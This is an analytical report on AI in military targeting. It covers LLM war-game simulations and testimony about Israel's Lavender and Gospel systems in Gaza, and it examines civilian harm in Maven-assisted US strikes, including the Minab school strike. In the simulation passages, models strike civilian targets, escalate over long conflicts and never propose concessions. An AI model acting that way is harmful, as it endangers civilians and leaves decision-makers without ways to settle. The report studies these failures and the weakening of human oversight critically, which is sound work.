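Six nations with three actions in each of 14 turns can take 252 actions. Random choices would have produced about 42 civilian strikes per simulation, so all three models mostly avoided such targets. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the list of actions explicitly labeled the targets as civilian, and a single deliberate strike on a refugee camp is a grave crime. The difference in the number of civilian strikes was statistically reliable only between Llama and Gemini. The number varied little by region.

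Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three historical attacks. A bridge counts as 5 and a hospital as 210. The average for the strikes that models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces reportedly needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President for a strike expected to kill 30 civilians. The figures are too rough to show that the models approached that limit, but the rise suggests that a model that passes a one-question test may behave worse in a long conflict.

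Drinkall acknowledges that filling half the list with strikes may have encouraged violence, and that he had no human players for comparison. The count of attacks on "grey zone" dual-use targets is also hard to interpret, because the law has no such category. A bridge either is or isn't a military objective at the time of the attack. A high count could reflect many lawful attacks on supply routes or many unlawful ones.

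### What simulators measure well and badly

Speed is easy to measure in all these trials because time can be measured the same way in an exercise as in a war. Consistency is nearly as easy to measure. Drinkall could give a model the same crisis 30 times, whereas a human staff would remember the first attempt. An army can repeat tests in this way to reject a tool whose advice changes for no good reason.

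Legality is much harder to test. In Drinkall's simulations, the target was already labeled a hospital, but an officer in a war has to find out whether a building is one. His harm scores also cover only one side of the rule of proportionality, since they do not measure the military advantage of a strike.

Consequences are harder still, because a simulator includes only those its designers thought of. COA-GPT's score covers only the battle, not later consequences such as survivors seeking revenge or allies leaving the war. Designers could subtract points for these, but they would have to guess how likely and how bad each one was, and the simulator would then reward plans that suited their guesses. Drinkall cites Emery's related suspicion that abstract computer war games encourage escalation by hiding the moral consequences of players' decisions.

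### Advice on whether to go to war

A government has to decide whether to fight before anyone can give a planning tool its mission. Different law applies to this decision, including the rules on self-defense. There is a reasonable case for letting software advise on it, because leaders often expect an enemy to back down when they want it to, and a model could show them other possibilities. Payne thinks simulated crises could test alliances and deterrence in thousands of games. The models in his study also predicted their opponents fairly well when there was no deadline. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

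But the forecasts failed when an opponent departed from its past behavior. Just before GPT-5.2 launched its "strictly limited" strikes, Gemini 3 Flash predicted a conventional mobilization because its opponent had a record of empty threats. A government deciding on war cares most about such departures, and history offers few cases to learn from. Payne points out that nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years and that no great power has used one in a crisis with another. The KGB's analysts had the same difficulty when they tried to compute the danger of an American attack.

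The models' failure to concede anything is a further reason for caution. A targeting tool that omits the option to wait may lead an officer to strike one building too soon, but an AI adviser that never proposes a concession could leave a cabinet with many ways to fight and no terms on which to settle. Speed also matters much less in decisions about war than in targeting. A government under missile attack may have only minutes, but one deciding whether to start a war can usually take weeks and consult people who disagree.

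Software could influence the decision even if no leader asks it whether to fight. Military staffs tell governments what their forces could do, and having many workable plans may make a war look easier to win. In the DASH trials, "workable" referred to matters such as routes, fuel and timing. A minister told that 97 percent of the plans are workable would know that the aircraft can probably reach their targets, but not whether destroying those targets would persuade the enemy to stop fighting.

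## Insiders' testimony on targeting in Gaza

Simulations leave out what happens when officers are angry, frightened and under orders to find more targets. The fullest account of advisory software in those conditions comes from Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war, which began after Hamas and other armed groups attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed nearly 1,200 people. Most of them spoke anonymously to Yuval Abraham, a journalist for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call. The Israeli military disputes much of what they told him. It has not let outsiders examine its systems, so nobody else can determine exactly how they work (Sylvia, 2025).

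### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other objects as targets. The military says it combines data from many sources and suggests which objects an analyst should investigate for links to an armed group. The army first used Gospel in operations in 2021. It became more important in the 2023 war, when the army began to run out of the targets it had already compiled. Two people familiar with the operation said Gospel could then quickly generate hundreds more, according to the NZ Herald. A former intelligence officer called it a "mass assassination factory" in an earlier +972 report that The Conversation summarizes.

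Six intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war told Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, that Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The system learns from data on known militants and looks for people with similar features. The commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, had proposed such a machine in a 2021 book under a pen name. His examples of incriminating features included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. The book is evidence that a senior officer wanted a tool like this, but not of how the army's version works.

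Where's Daddy tracks people already on the list and alerts the army when one of them enters his family's home. Officers told Abraham that the army preferred to strike men at home, usually at night, because they were easiest to find there. The alert therefore tends to come when the man's family is with him. He may also have left by the time the bomb falls, or his phone may have entered the house without him. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that in many cases the target turned out not to have been in the house. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools, including these three, used faulty data and inexact approximations.

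### The officers' figures

Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, according to Abraham. The military says that Hamas has tens of thousands of militants, so the length of the list does not by itself indicate error. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* quotes an officer, interviewed by the Guardian, who described 37,000 as the peak. He said the number changed constantly because it depended on how the army defined a Hamas operative. With a broader definition, police officers and civil defense workers also appeared on the list.

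The officers told Abraham that the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. After the approval, officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. The 20-second figure is widely quoted, but it is one person's estimate of his own habits. Others also described the checks as perfunctory.

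The officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter it targeted, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Fortune (2024) notes that the army had earlier reserved such assassinations for senior operatives it had thoroughly vetted.

### What a 10 percent error rate implies

A ten percent error rate among the 37,000 people flagged would mean that 3,700 were wrongly marked. The rate must be a share of those flagged, because a tenth of all civilians in Gaza would be more than 200,000 people. If the staff checked 400 names and found 40 mistakes, sampling error alone would put the number of wrongly marked people between about 2,700 and 4,900. These are estimates of people wrongly marked, not of people killed by mistake, since the army did not strike everyone on the list.

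The sample may also have come from a shorter list. Suppose it represented 20,000 high-scoring people, 2,000 of whom were wrongly marked. If the army then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 people, 30 percent of them wrongly, the full list would contain 7,100 mistakes, an error rate of 19 percent. An army has to repeat the check each time it changes its threshold.

Even a perfect score in the sample would not have shown that attacking these people was lawful. The staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed people who did no fighting. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers told Abraham that the developers had trained it partly on data about employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A checker who defined militants just as loosely would have counted such an employee as a correct result.

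The check also can't establish whether a man is at home, who else is there or whether the army could attack him somewhere else, all of which matter for proportionality and precautions. An officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong, but not which one, has a reason to examine every name.

Reviewers might have been able to examine all 37,000 names. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through the list in 26 eight-hour shifts. At 20 minutes each, the work would take about 12,300 hours, or a month for fifty reviewers. Trained analysts were surely scarce in October 2023, and some targets would have needed much longer than 20 minutes, but the list was short enough to allow more than a glance at each name.

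### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups. It denied using AI that identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which the IDF (2024) updated in October 2026, describes a series of human decisions: an analyst must independently assess the intelligence on each proposed target, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the finding, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. According to the IDF, neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

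Part of this reply contradicts the officers. If Lavender computes a score for how likely each person is to be a militant, it makes a prediction, whatever the army calls it. The rest describes procedure, and busy officers can skip an independent assessment that the procedure requires. The ban on relying solely on Lavender would also mean little if confirming that the target was a man counted as a second source. The IDF's demand for an independent assessment is much stricter, and an officer could hardly meet it in 20 seconds.

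The military has described Gospel in different ways. In December 2023 it said it was using AI to select many of its targets in real time, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). It now says that Gospel only suggests where analysts should look. The two statements are compatible if "select" meant "propose", but the first suggests that the AI, rather than an analyst, chose the buildings.

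The IDF also told the Washington Post that, if anything, its tools had "minimized collateral damage", as The Jerusalem Post reports. Software can reduce the damage from a single strike by helping planners choose a smaller bomb or a better angle, but total collateral damage across the campaign could still have risen if the software also led to many more strikes.

### Official statements and testimony since 2025

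The New York Times interviewed more than a hundred people for an article published in December 2024. Three officers told the newspaper that some units treated anyone listed on Lavender as a confirmed militant. The IDF (2025) replied that it was unaware of such cases and that they would breach its protocols. It suggested that the three officers might not have known about later checks by commanders, and noted that the newspaper had not described the practice as general. The IDF's reading of the article is fair, but some units may still have broken the rules.

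The IDF denied giving officers sweeping authority to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. It said that its regulations require higher-level approval when the expected harm exceeds certain thresholds, and that commanders must assess proportionality for every strike. The officers and the IDF could be describing the same order. If a rule let a mid-ranking commander approve strikes with up to 20 expected civilian deaths, a military lawyer would see a limit on that commander's authority, while an officer with a long queue of targets might treat it as permission to accept 20 deaths.

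In the same statement, the IDF agreed with The New York Times that, in some phases of the war, officers often lacked the time or resources for certain ways of estimating civilian harm. It said that this did not violate the law, which judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them. The IDF also acknowledged criticism of estimates based on how many people had left a whole neighborhood. Such estimates can be wrong for a single building. For example, if a building has 60 residents and three-quarters of the district's population has left, the estimate would be 15, under a limit of 20, but a strike could kill 60 if everyone in the building had stayed.

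In September 2026 Abraham and his fellow director Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage and based on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Abraham and Szor concluded that the mass killing of civilians was intentional, which the IDF rejects. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* correctly objects that the law requires armies to estimate civilian harm, so the existence of these estimates is not evidence that Israel targeted civilians. It also notes that Abraham's own sources said strikes remained "subject to an examination of collateral damage". The dispute is therefore about the limits on civilian harm, the quality of the estimates and what officers did when an estimate came close to a limit.

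The IDF answered the film in detail on 1 October. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the IDF denied its directives ever automatically authorized a fixed number of civilian deaths, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander. The IDF also argued that the interviewees knew only the early, intelligence-gathering stages, and that the film cited no directives and gave no dates or places for the alleged strikes. *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (i24NEWS, 2026) reports that the IDF had no copy of the film and relied partly on a representative who had attended a screening.

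The Guardian, which produced the film and put it online on 7 December, replied that some interviewees had taken part in the final approval of strikes. It said it had checked their testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources. According to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026), the military has still not disclosed how many civilians and combatants were killed in the strikes at issue, or how often officers overrode the software's recommendations.

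### How advice shapes a legal judgment

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) challenge the assumption that decision-support software is harmless because a person decides. The joint targeting cycle is the sequence in which armed forces set objectives, develop and rank targets, choose weapons, approve and carry out strikes, and assess the results. Using the reported Israeli systems as their case, Dorsey and Bo argue that software now affects how armed forces identify, select and nominate targets, and so can limit or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions.

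The duty to take precautions requires a commander who approves a strike on a house to verify that the man inside is a lawful target. If Lavender's list is the reason for suspecting him, and the analyst has added only that he is male, the commander's file contains little that could reveal a mistake. Lawyers who later review the expected civilian deaths won't catch the mistake, because they take the man's status for granted. Dorsey and Bo identify speed, system errors and cognitive bias as reasons oversight can fail.

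Their account of the facts relies on reports of how the systems were used, so it doesn't independently confirm the testimony. But part of their argument holds even if the military's description is entirely accurate. If Gospel suggests one building out of thousands for an analyst to investigate, it has already influenced which buildings can become targets that day, however carefully the analyst studies it.

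In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak present their finding that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. The testimony supports this conclusion more easily for the army's reported use of Lavender than for the software alone, because an analyst could lawfully use the same scores as leads for a long investigation. GRIP's *Algorithmic targeting* (2025) captures this difference by distinguishing meaningful human control from "nominal human input", a phrase from a communication by the State of Palestine to the United Nations.

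### What the software did and what commanders chose

According to the officers, the software scored people, proposed buildings to strike and reported when men came home. Commanders decided how high a score made someone a target, how much to check it, whether to strike men at home, how many bystanders could be killed and how fast to proceed. They could have made any of these decisions differently and still ranked people by score.

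The limit on civilian deaths may have mattered more than the error rate. If the army made 100 strikes on supposed junior fighters, each expected to kill 20 civilians, the most the reported limit allowed, 2,000 bystanders could die. With a 10 percent error rate, ten of those strikes would be aimed at the wrong man, and up to 200 of the bystanders would die without any military gain. Halving the error rate would mean five fewer strikes aimed at the wrong man, but the 100 strikes could still kill 2,000 bystanders. Lowering the limit from 20 to 5 would reduce the permitted deaths by 1,500. Most real strikes probably had estimates below the limit, and some were called off because the estimate was too high.

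Officers told the Guardian that their superiors constantly demanded more targets and shouted at them. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites a Yedioth Ahronoth account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. When the chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. The chief of staff said the army did not have that many approved targets, and Netanyahu reportedly answered, "I don't care about targets." By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

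Ben Daniel argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. The figures only partly support him. The army averaged 750 targets a day in the first two days, before new targets from the software could have made much difference, and about 430 a day over the first 35 days. The software probably helped to sustain the bombing after the old target list ran low, but a government that did not care about targets could have bombed without it. His stronger argument is that thousands of strikes can each look defensible on paper, so the approval of individual strikes is weak evidence about the total harm.

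The officers gave different reasons for accepting Lavender's output. One told the Guardian that he had added nothing except a "stamp of approval", which resembles what Schwarz fears will happen when people work at a machine's pace. Another, who like his colleagues had lost people on 7 October, trusted the machine more than a grieving soldier because it "did it coldly". These reasons call for different remedies, since training might reduce excessive trust in software but would do little for an officer whose commander demands more targets. Pressure from commanders is more likely to be the main cause, because the experiments found Israeli soldiers wary of software.

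### How far the testimony can be trusted

The officers had direct knowledge of a secret process, and several independently described a list that people barely checked. Some also implicated themselves in what they regarded as serious crimes, which people seldom do without reason. Anonymity reduces the personal risk of such an admission, but the officers had reason to want it because they feared retaliation. The New York Times's reporting is a valuable check because it came from a different newsroom.

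But the witnesses are few, and some may appear in more than one source. Abraham wrote the 2024 article and co-directed the film, and he and Szor say that some of the film's testimony came from their earlier reports. So the 24 soldiers may include some of the original six, and the three officers in the New York Times may overlap with them too. People who agree to talk to a critical magazine may also be more troubled by what they saw than their colleagues, although Abraham and Szor say that some spoke out of pride.

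The testimony is good evidence that perfunctory review happened, but weak evidence of how common it was. No officer could know how every unit worked, and none has published logs from which outsiders could calculate an average review time. The IDF objects that intelligence officers saw only the early stages. This objection has some force, because a 20-second check is much less alarming if somebody later examines the target's identity for an hour. The Guardian answered that some witnesses took part in final approvals, which makes such a later examination less likely but doesn't rule it out.

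The military has better access to the facts, but it has an interest in the outcome and has published mainly its rules. It probably holds records that could settle most of the dispute.

| Question | Officers' account | Military's account | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Lavender predict who is a militant? | It scores almost everyone in Gaza | It only organizes existing intelligence | The database's fields, and its thresholds by date |
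| How thoroughly did analysts check? | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | They assessed each target independently | Logs of the time spent, sources opened and targets rejected |
| How often was Lavender wrong? | About 10 percent of a sample | Its tools reduce errors | The sample, the definition of a militant and the evidence used |
| Did the army approve civilian deaths in advance? | Yes, 15 to 20 per junior fighter | No, commanders assessed each strike | Dated orders, estimates and refusals |
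| Did strikes hit the intended people? | The target was often absent | The IDF assesses its strikes afterward | Damage assessments, compared with the names of the dead |

Investigators would need the records for a random sample of strikes, because the strikes known through complaints are probably unusual. They would also need evidence from the ground, since a log can list a fighter as killed when the strike killed only his family. The military could release the share of people marked by Lavender whom analysts rejected each week, which would be useful and wouldn't expose any source. If a tenth of the list was wrong, analysts who caught every mistake would have rejected about a tenth of the names, and a rejection rate near zero would mean that they missed almost all the mistakes.

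## Investigations of American strikes after Maven's introduction

Outside investigators can often establish who died in an American strike by collecting names, photographs and neighbors' accounts, but they rarely know whether software helped choose the target. Some have therefore compared civilian harm before and after the military began using Maven in a country, and others have reconstructed a single strike in enough detail to see what the software contributed. The comparisons cover hundreds of strikes but can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes at the time. A reconstruction can't show how common a mistake is.

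### Somalia before and after December 2017

According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the project's computer vision reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that housed American special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi used that month to divide the records of Airwars, a London-based group that tracks civilian harm, into two-year periods. Airwars and The Intercept published the investigation together in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the counts, and the deaths per strike can be calculated from them.

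| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to the higher toll per strike. Maven's purpose was to find more targets faster, so it could have contributed to those 35 deaths without mislabeling anything.

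The rise in harm per strike is less certain than it appears in the table. The rate rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31). If the risk per strike had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide more than a quarter of the time.

American rules for strikes also changed in 2017. Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed that requirement there. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. These changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even without new software. After a 2018 strike killed a woman and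 a child, a Pentagon inquiry published by The Intercept (2023) found that the people responsible had followed standard procedures.

The new rules came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes about fifteen months under the old rules and nine under the new ones. A better test would compare those nine months with the first nine months of 2018, when the looser rules still applied and Maven was in use. But this test would cover few strikes, and commanders may have taken a while to use their new freedom. Researchers could also look for a country where the rules loosened in the same way but Maven wasn't used.

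A different starting point can reverse the result. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* gives older Airwars figures by presidency. Under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, 67 American actions killed at least 59 civilians, or 0.88 per action. In Trump's first term, 276 actions killed at least 134, or 0.49 per action, so the rate fell. These figures include ground raids, so they are not a fair test of air strikes either, but they show that a change from 0.39 to 0.52 is weak evidence that strikes became deadlier for civilians.

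Changes in data collection may also matter. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019. Outside attention also grew after 2017, and more investigators will usually find more deaths. The Nation describes an Amnesty International investigation that found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes. Official records are not an easy alternative, because the US Africa Command repeatedly claimed to have killed no civilians. The Intercept (2019) reports that the command publicly cleared an August 2018 strike although its internal assessment raised doubts about how it decided who was a civilian.

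It is not always clear whether the United States carried out a given strike. According to a critique on Hiiraan Online, Airwars sometimes infers an American role from general references to "international partners", which could mean other countries' forces. Airwars' archive gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions over nearly nineteen years. The new comparison includes at least 104 deaths from only four of those years, so it presumably includes reports with weaker attribution.

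The early software may have been too inaccurate to change much. Manson reports that the first models detected objects in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions with less than 30 percent accuracy, and at times less than 10 percent. Somalia may have been an easier setting, because engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But if detection was as poor in Somalia as elsewhere, the software is unlikely to have caused a sudden rise in strikes.

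For these reasons, the comparison can't show that AI caused the additional deaths. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across a large sample of cases when the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The title of the version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), is accurate about the order of events but suggests that AI caused the increase.

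The comparison is more useful against the opposite claim. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. If it had greatly reduced harm in Somalia, the counts might show it, but they don't. Looser rules could have hidden an improvement, though. If the rules alone would have raised the toll to 0.7 deaths per strike and Maven brought it down to 0.52, the counts would be the same as those recorded. They therefore neither support nor refute the spokesperson's claim.

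If the Pentagon stated which strikes involved Maven, outsiders could run a proper test by comparing assisted and unassisted strikes in the same country under the same rules. It once did so for strikes in Iraq. Airwars writes that Central Command's chief technology officer said machine learning had helped identify those targets, the first such public statement about individual strikes. Local reports said the strikes killed up to three civilians. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

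### The vehicle at Barisha

Maven's contribution is clearer in an October 2019 strike in Syria. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. About 300 meters away, a 35-year-old farm laborer named Barakat was riding home with two friends from work at an olive press. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound, and the people watching missed the friends' vehicle. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected it and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

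An engineer would count this detection as a success, because there was a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was to infer that a vehicle close to the raid was a threat. To judge the threat, the commander would have needed to know who was inside or where they were going, but he had soldiers nearby to protect and probably very little time. If a model finds more vehicles, people have to make more of these judgments, and the model doesn't help them tell farm workers from reinforcements.

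The software's causal role seems clearer here than in Somalia, since the commander would probably not have attacked a vehicle that nobody had noticed. By the same reasoning, the software might have saved American lives if the vehicle had carried fighters. But the evidence for Maven's role comes from a single book, and the US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The military opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

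### A school in an old military record

The most closely studied American strike since Maven's introduction hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a paramilitary force, in a building that had once belonged to the base. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that the building was fenced off and converted more than a decade earlier. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites a satellite analysis by Amnesty International that dates the dividing wall to between 2013 and 2016.

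Much of what is publicly known about the American side comes from a September 2026 investigation by Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in an unpublished internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes their account. American databases had listed the compound as military for years, although builders appear to have finished the walls and separate entrances by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings.

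An analyst could have corrected the record by comparing that image with the database, and by 2019 one had noticed the changes. The analyst entered the finding in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, so it never reached the people who chose targets. An American official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that the discovery had not spread sufficiently among staffs and agencies. The official may also have been one of Bloomberg's sources, so the two reports may not be independent.

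The information was also public. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school had a local business listing and a website with dozens of photographs of children at work and play. A reviewer could have found these without a clearance or an AI model by searching for the place by name. But the military record gave reviewers no reason to search, because it described the building as part of a base.

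The Pentagon also keeps a no-strike list of hospitals, schools and other protected sites. In late 2022, at the direction of Congress, it created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose tasks included updating the list. Wes Bryant, who ran the office's civilian-harm assessments, told the Associated Press that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts stopped this work, and that staff had known the list was out of date while he was still there. The cuts therefore removed a chance to correct a list that was already out of date. The school had been separate from the base for years before the office existed.

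Bloomberg's sources said that Hegseth's orders had cut civilian-harm staff by roughly 90 percent across the Pentagon. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had one such specialist left out of ten, and none reviewed the Minab site. At 20 minutes per target, one person would need about 42 eight-hour days to review 1,000 targets, and ten people would need just over four. The team of ten could have reviewed the whole list if it had been sent a week ahead, but with less time the team might have had to choose which targets to examine.

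### A thousand targets in a day

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with Maven's help. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit by American forces in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. That average is lower than the roughly 430 a day that the Israeli army claimed for the first five weeks in Gaza. But Airwars found that the attackers hit more sites in the opening days of this campaign than in the opening days of other recent American or Israeli campaigns.

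Speed alone doesn't explain the Minab mistake. The base was a fixed site, so analysts could have studied it months earlier, unlike a launcher that appears for ten minutes. Bloomberg's sources blamed an order, issued in the last days of February, to launch an extensive assault. They said it left staff far less time to finalize targets than in earlier wars. If staff had four days, an hour of review for each of 1,000 targets would have taken 32 people working eight-hour shifts. Commanders whose forces can hit 1,000 targets in a day could assign that many reviewers.

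Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, according to the same sources, and the site at Minab was among those it recommended for the first day. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. When it flagged nothing, they seem to have assumed that the record was sound. This was a form of automation bias that the aircraft-identification experiments could not measure, in which people fail to act because a machine gives no warning.

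Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the staff's reported expectation and Palantir's statement are both accurate, the staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not think Maven was meant to perform. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is meant to prevent such a gap. It required somebody at Central Command to know what the software didn't check and to accept responsibility for checking it.

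Earlier official accounts gave software a smaller role. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026), which draws on two American officials who knew of the preliminary findings in March, attributes the strike to a "targeting error" and to long outdated coordinates that another defense agency had supplied. Klare notes that officials also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they described as "human error in wartime". These accounts are consistent with Bloomberg's if people failed to correct the record, Maven added it to the list and reviewers assumed that the software had checked it. Erfan reports in his headline that the Pentagon blames AI, but in his summary he lists reliance on AI as only one failure, alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts.

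All these people had reasons to favor their own accounts. Officers may prefer to blame software, Palantir to blame data, and a former member of an office that had been cut to blame the cuts. Publishing the Pentagon's review would help outsiders weigh these accounts, especially if the review included a log of who opened the Minab record and what they saw.

A staff without Maven might also have struck the school, since a list compiled by hand from the same database would have contained the same entry. But people who spend hours on a list may open a recent image, and a soccer pitch inside a supposed naval base might have made them curious. Nobody can say how likely that was. Bryant told Turse that targeters should treat the image and intelligence they receive as "just the start", but he also said that reliance on outdated imagery was common.

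David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that this was his own assessment and that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. He is probably right. But an officer who approved the strike from the database entry would have confirmed a label that had been wrong for about a decade. To catch the error, the officer would have needed evidence from a different source, such as a recent image, the analyst's note or the school's website.

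The pace also didn't bring the quick victory its supporters hoped for. Nearly nine months into the war, O'Connor writes, Iran was still striking the American military presence in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told him that armies use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with military success. Maven could help produce a list of 1,000 targets, but it didn't predict whether destroying them would end the war.

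### The morning of the strike

At around 9:40 in the morning, school staff in Minab heard that Tehran was being bombed. They decided to send the children home and telephoned parents, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools were closing across the country. One father collected his ten-year-old and offered a ride to two young relatives, who told him their own father was on his way, and ten minutes later he heard the explosions.

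Airwars (2026) records the account of Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who was in the schoolyard when a missile hit the school steps at around 11:16. A second missile struck less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said staff had moved a group of students to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit there too.

Nobody could have stopped the strike in the seconds between the missiles, but more than an hour and a half had passed between the first news from Tehran and the explosion at the school. For part of that time, parents were arriving to fetch their children. Someone watching the compound from above might have noticed them, but no public account establishes whether anyone was watching. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants investigators to determine whether those responsible should have known that the school would be full before midday.

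It also concluded that the attackers used highly accurate guided weapons, not missiles that had gone astray. The missiles probably hit the building somebody had selected, so better guidance would not have saved the children. Suchman's distinction between hitting a chosen point and choosing a lawful target applies here.

Accounts differ on the number of missiles. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted two cruise missiles, and Airwars records at least two. Iran's education ministry said the school was attacked three times. Ground News' *Who bombed Iran’s Minab elementary school?* reports that Amnesty described a "triple-tap" strike. The Associated Press could not verify how many missiles hit the building.

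The death tolls differ too.

| Source | Dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| UN and Iranian officials, March | At least 168 | More than 100 under 12 |
| American officials quoted by Turse | At least 175 | Most of the dead |
| Prosecutor of Minab, April | 156 | 120 students |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |

Airwars' minimum is the best-supported figure. Its researchers identified all 157 by name, and they add a name from an official list only after finding an independent source for it. They grouped siblings and linked children to parents who died with them, which helps avoid counting anyone twice. Every child they identified was 13 or younger. The UN mission's figures are identical, so they may rely partly on Airwars' work. The prosecutor's total includes a six-month-old fetus.

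The highest figure may cover more than the school, since Reuters gives 175 as the number of people killed in Minab that day. The prosecutor's lower figure is credible partly because it was inconvenient for his own government, whose state media had reported 168 deaths. After he announced his count, Iran's soccer team still arrived at the World Cup wearing pins with the number 168. However, Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) states that its researchers could not independently corroborate the toll because they could not inspect the site or interview people there. Families told intermediaries that they feared retribution for speaking out.

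### Denials and an unpublished review

Four days after the strike, Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating and that the United States never targets civilians. Michigan Public (2026) also quotes Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, who called the attack deliberate and said it was partly meant to tie up Iranian forces with rescue work. The American officials who later spoke to reporters all described the strike as a mistake. On 7 March, President Trump said Iran had carried it out.

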